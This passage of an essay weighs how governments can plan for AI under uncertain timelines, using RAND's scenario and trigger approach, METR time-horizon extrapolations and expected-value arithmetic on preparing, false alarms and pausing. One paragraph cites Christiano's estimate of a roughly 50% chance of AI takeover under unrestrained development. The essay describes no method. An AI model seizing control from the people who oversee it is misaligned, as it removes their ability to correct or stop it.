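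Even so, the method can show which disagreements matter. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after a major attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that whether the guarantee saved taxpayers money depended mainly on two: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money across a very wide range of both, and Congress renewed it.

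Officials can ask the same kind of question about AI policy. To reject the preparations in the first example, they would have to believe that AI has less than a 5% chance of arriving before they are ready. People who disagree about whether AI will arrive in 2028 or 2045 might still agree that the chance is above 5%.

### RAND's scenarios and triggers

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for early AGI the same way.

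Planners say some investments would be useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international cooperation. They say other policies make sense only on some timelines. Strict safety rules in the near future make sense if timelines are short, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if they are longer.

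Planners also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Governments should base security measures on what a model can do before its release, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. They should keep supporting research regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can mostly wait until AI affects jobs or wages, but governments need years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance, so they should begin that work earlier.

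Language models did the primary drafting of the review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it, so its figures are worth comparing with their sources. Its survey dates match those in the paper by Grace and colleagues. Its explanation of the 69-year gap between those dates is doubtful, but this does not affect the recommendations.

Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, without any single result changing policy much. When the time comes, people also dispute whether a threshold matters or whether AI has reached it,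 as happened when METR reviewed Anthropic's own threshold.

The choice of measure can move a trigger by years. Suppose "several weeks" means three working weeks, or 120 hours. On METR's tests, the best 50% time horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months, so AI would reach 120 hours around March 2027. Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours in October and a doubling time of five months. At that rate, AI would reach 120 hours around March 2029.

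A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. At METR's latest rate, AI would take about 15 months, or four doublings, to go from three-week tasks to year-long ones. If AI doubled the speed of its own progress, that would fall to about seven months. A government that needs a year to respond would be in time in the first case and too late in the second. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Planning around triggers makes the date matter less but the speed of takeoff matter more, and forecasters know even less about the speed than about the date. The safest course is to do the slow parts early, such as passing laws and hiring staff, and leave only quick decisions for later.

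Some people who expect AI soon think reacting to events would fail for another reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that governments can't regulate well until they know what they are aiming for. The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A to provide such a goal. It is a year-by-year scenario to 2040 in which the United States makes good decisions and agrees on joint AI regulation with China. Even if events did not follow the scenario, a government could use it to judge whether its quick decisions were moving it toward that goal.

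### Resilience, the sceptics' version

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society much more slowly than the AI Futures Project does, but they recommend some of the same measures as RAND. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they favour resilience policies, which help society withstand harm from AI even if nobody predicted it. Their examples include requiring accident reports, protecting whistleblowers and increasing technical expertise in government.

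They are much more critical of attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers. They think this would make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those developers getting things right. Someone who thinks a single copy of a powerful model could cause a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the restrictions. Both sides can therefore partly agree on resilience as a policy, but it doesn't settle what to do about the most dangerous models.

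Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting probabilities on human extinction, not to forecasting in general. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which reprints their 2024 essay with a new introduction, says that putting numbers on forecasts is usually good and that Narayanan advises the LEAP forecasting panel. A government doesn't need a probability of extinction to justify accident reporting, because it can point to accidents that have already happened. It would still need some idea of how bad future accidents could be to decide how much to spend.

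### Can a broad range excuse any plan?

If AI could arrive in three years or in 100, Ord expects many ministers to simply choose the date that suits their existing plans. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because experts also think it credible that it won't erupt. He also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only the bluntest responses may be left.

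A broad range of dates rules out many plans, because a good plan has to cope with both ends of the range. Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that AI won't transform the world by 2027, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

Broad ranges could also lead to too much spending, since a planner can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a small chance of disaster. Sarma and colleagues make this point too, noting that the harm from overreacting, such as research that never happens, is harder to see than the damage from a disaster. Planners can guard against this by judging each precaution by what it adds to the ones already in place. If earlier measures have cut the possible loss from 20 to 4, another measure that costs 1 is worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival is above 25%, even if it removes all the remaining loss. A more precise forecast might then matter to the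 decision again.

### What false alarms cost

If preparing is worthwhile at a 10% chance of early arrival, then nine times out of ten the people who prepared will appear to have worried about nothing. They may find it harder to persuade anyone the next time. If each false alarm costs 2 in lost credibility, the government in the first example should prepare only if

20p > 1 + 2(1 − p), or p > 14%

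The threshold has risen from 5% to 14%, which is within the advisers' range of 10% to 60%. Therefore, credibility can make precision matter even when preparing is cheap.

But how much credibility people lose over a false alarm depends partly on how they give the warning. An official who says there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will arrive in 2027, and that the preparations will probably turn out to be unnecessary, has much less to explain if it doesn't arrive than one who announces that it will. Ord advises people to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI takes a long time. Preparations also look less like a false alarm if they are useful anyway. For example, inspectors can find faults in ordinary AI systems even if they never encounter a superhuman one.

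### When the response is expensive

Deciding on cheap preparations is easy, but pausing AI development could be very expensive. Suppose AI arriving too early would cause a loss of 20, and a pause costing 4 would halve that loss. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival is above 40%. If that chance is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, the average is 35%, and the government should not pause. Learning that the chance was 60% would change its decision and save 2 on average. There is a 50% chance of learning this, so it would be worth paying up to 1 to find out which figure was right.

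A more precise forecast would help planners decide whether to pause AI development, but only if it comes in time. If researchers need two years to produce it and advanced AI arrives in one, waiting for it has the same effect as deciding against a pause.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks there is already enough evidence to act. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expects much faster progress within the next year or two. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He would therefore probably slow down now, until people have the security and governance they need to stop later, when it matters most.

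Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once extinction is a possible outcome, almost any cost seems tolerable. For example, if the possible loss is a million instead of 20, a pause that costs 4 and halves the loss is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above one in 125,000. No AI forecaster could reliably distinguish that chance from one in a million. But Christiano's argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. People who reject it need to explain why the chance is far below 50%, or why a pause wouldn't reduce it.

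The article recommends following the Manhattan Project's example. In 1942, the project's scientists asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and before testing the bomb they calculated that it could not. Calculating the risk before a test is a good standard when the physics is known. AI researchers can't yet do a comparable calculation, and the example doesn't show whether they should keep building while they look for a way to do it.

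A government could lower the stakes of this decision by making a pause possible before deciding whether to pause. For example, it could negotiate with other countries and develop ways to check what large data centres are doing. These steps have much smaller drawbacks than a pause, so they are worth taking at a lower probability, although they would still need to be ready in time.

### Has the credible range narrowed?

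Ord published his essay in March 2026, and some forecasters now think the evidence supports a much narrower range. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If they are right, a new two-year project has roughly an even chance of finishing too late, and Ord's advice to start ten-year projects looks much worse.

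The recent record of Lifland and colleagues is a reason for caution. In August, they wrote that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they moved those dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Naam still rejects the fastest forecasts, so the disagreement that led Ord to recommend a broad range remains.

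But a planner with a broad range should still take the new forecast seriously. Suppose a planner gave transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2028 until November, and now gives the new forecast of 50% a quarter of the weight. If the planner treats the two milestones as the same, the chance rises to about 16%. Most of the probability is still on later dates, so long projects keep much of their value. But measures that could be ready within a year are now worth about three times as much.

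That assumes such measures exist. Zvi says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, spending more on the existing plans would do little to prepare for early arrival, however likely it is. The only useful preparation for 2027 would then be to slow AI down, which Lifland and colleagues recommend.
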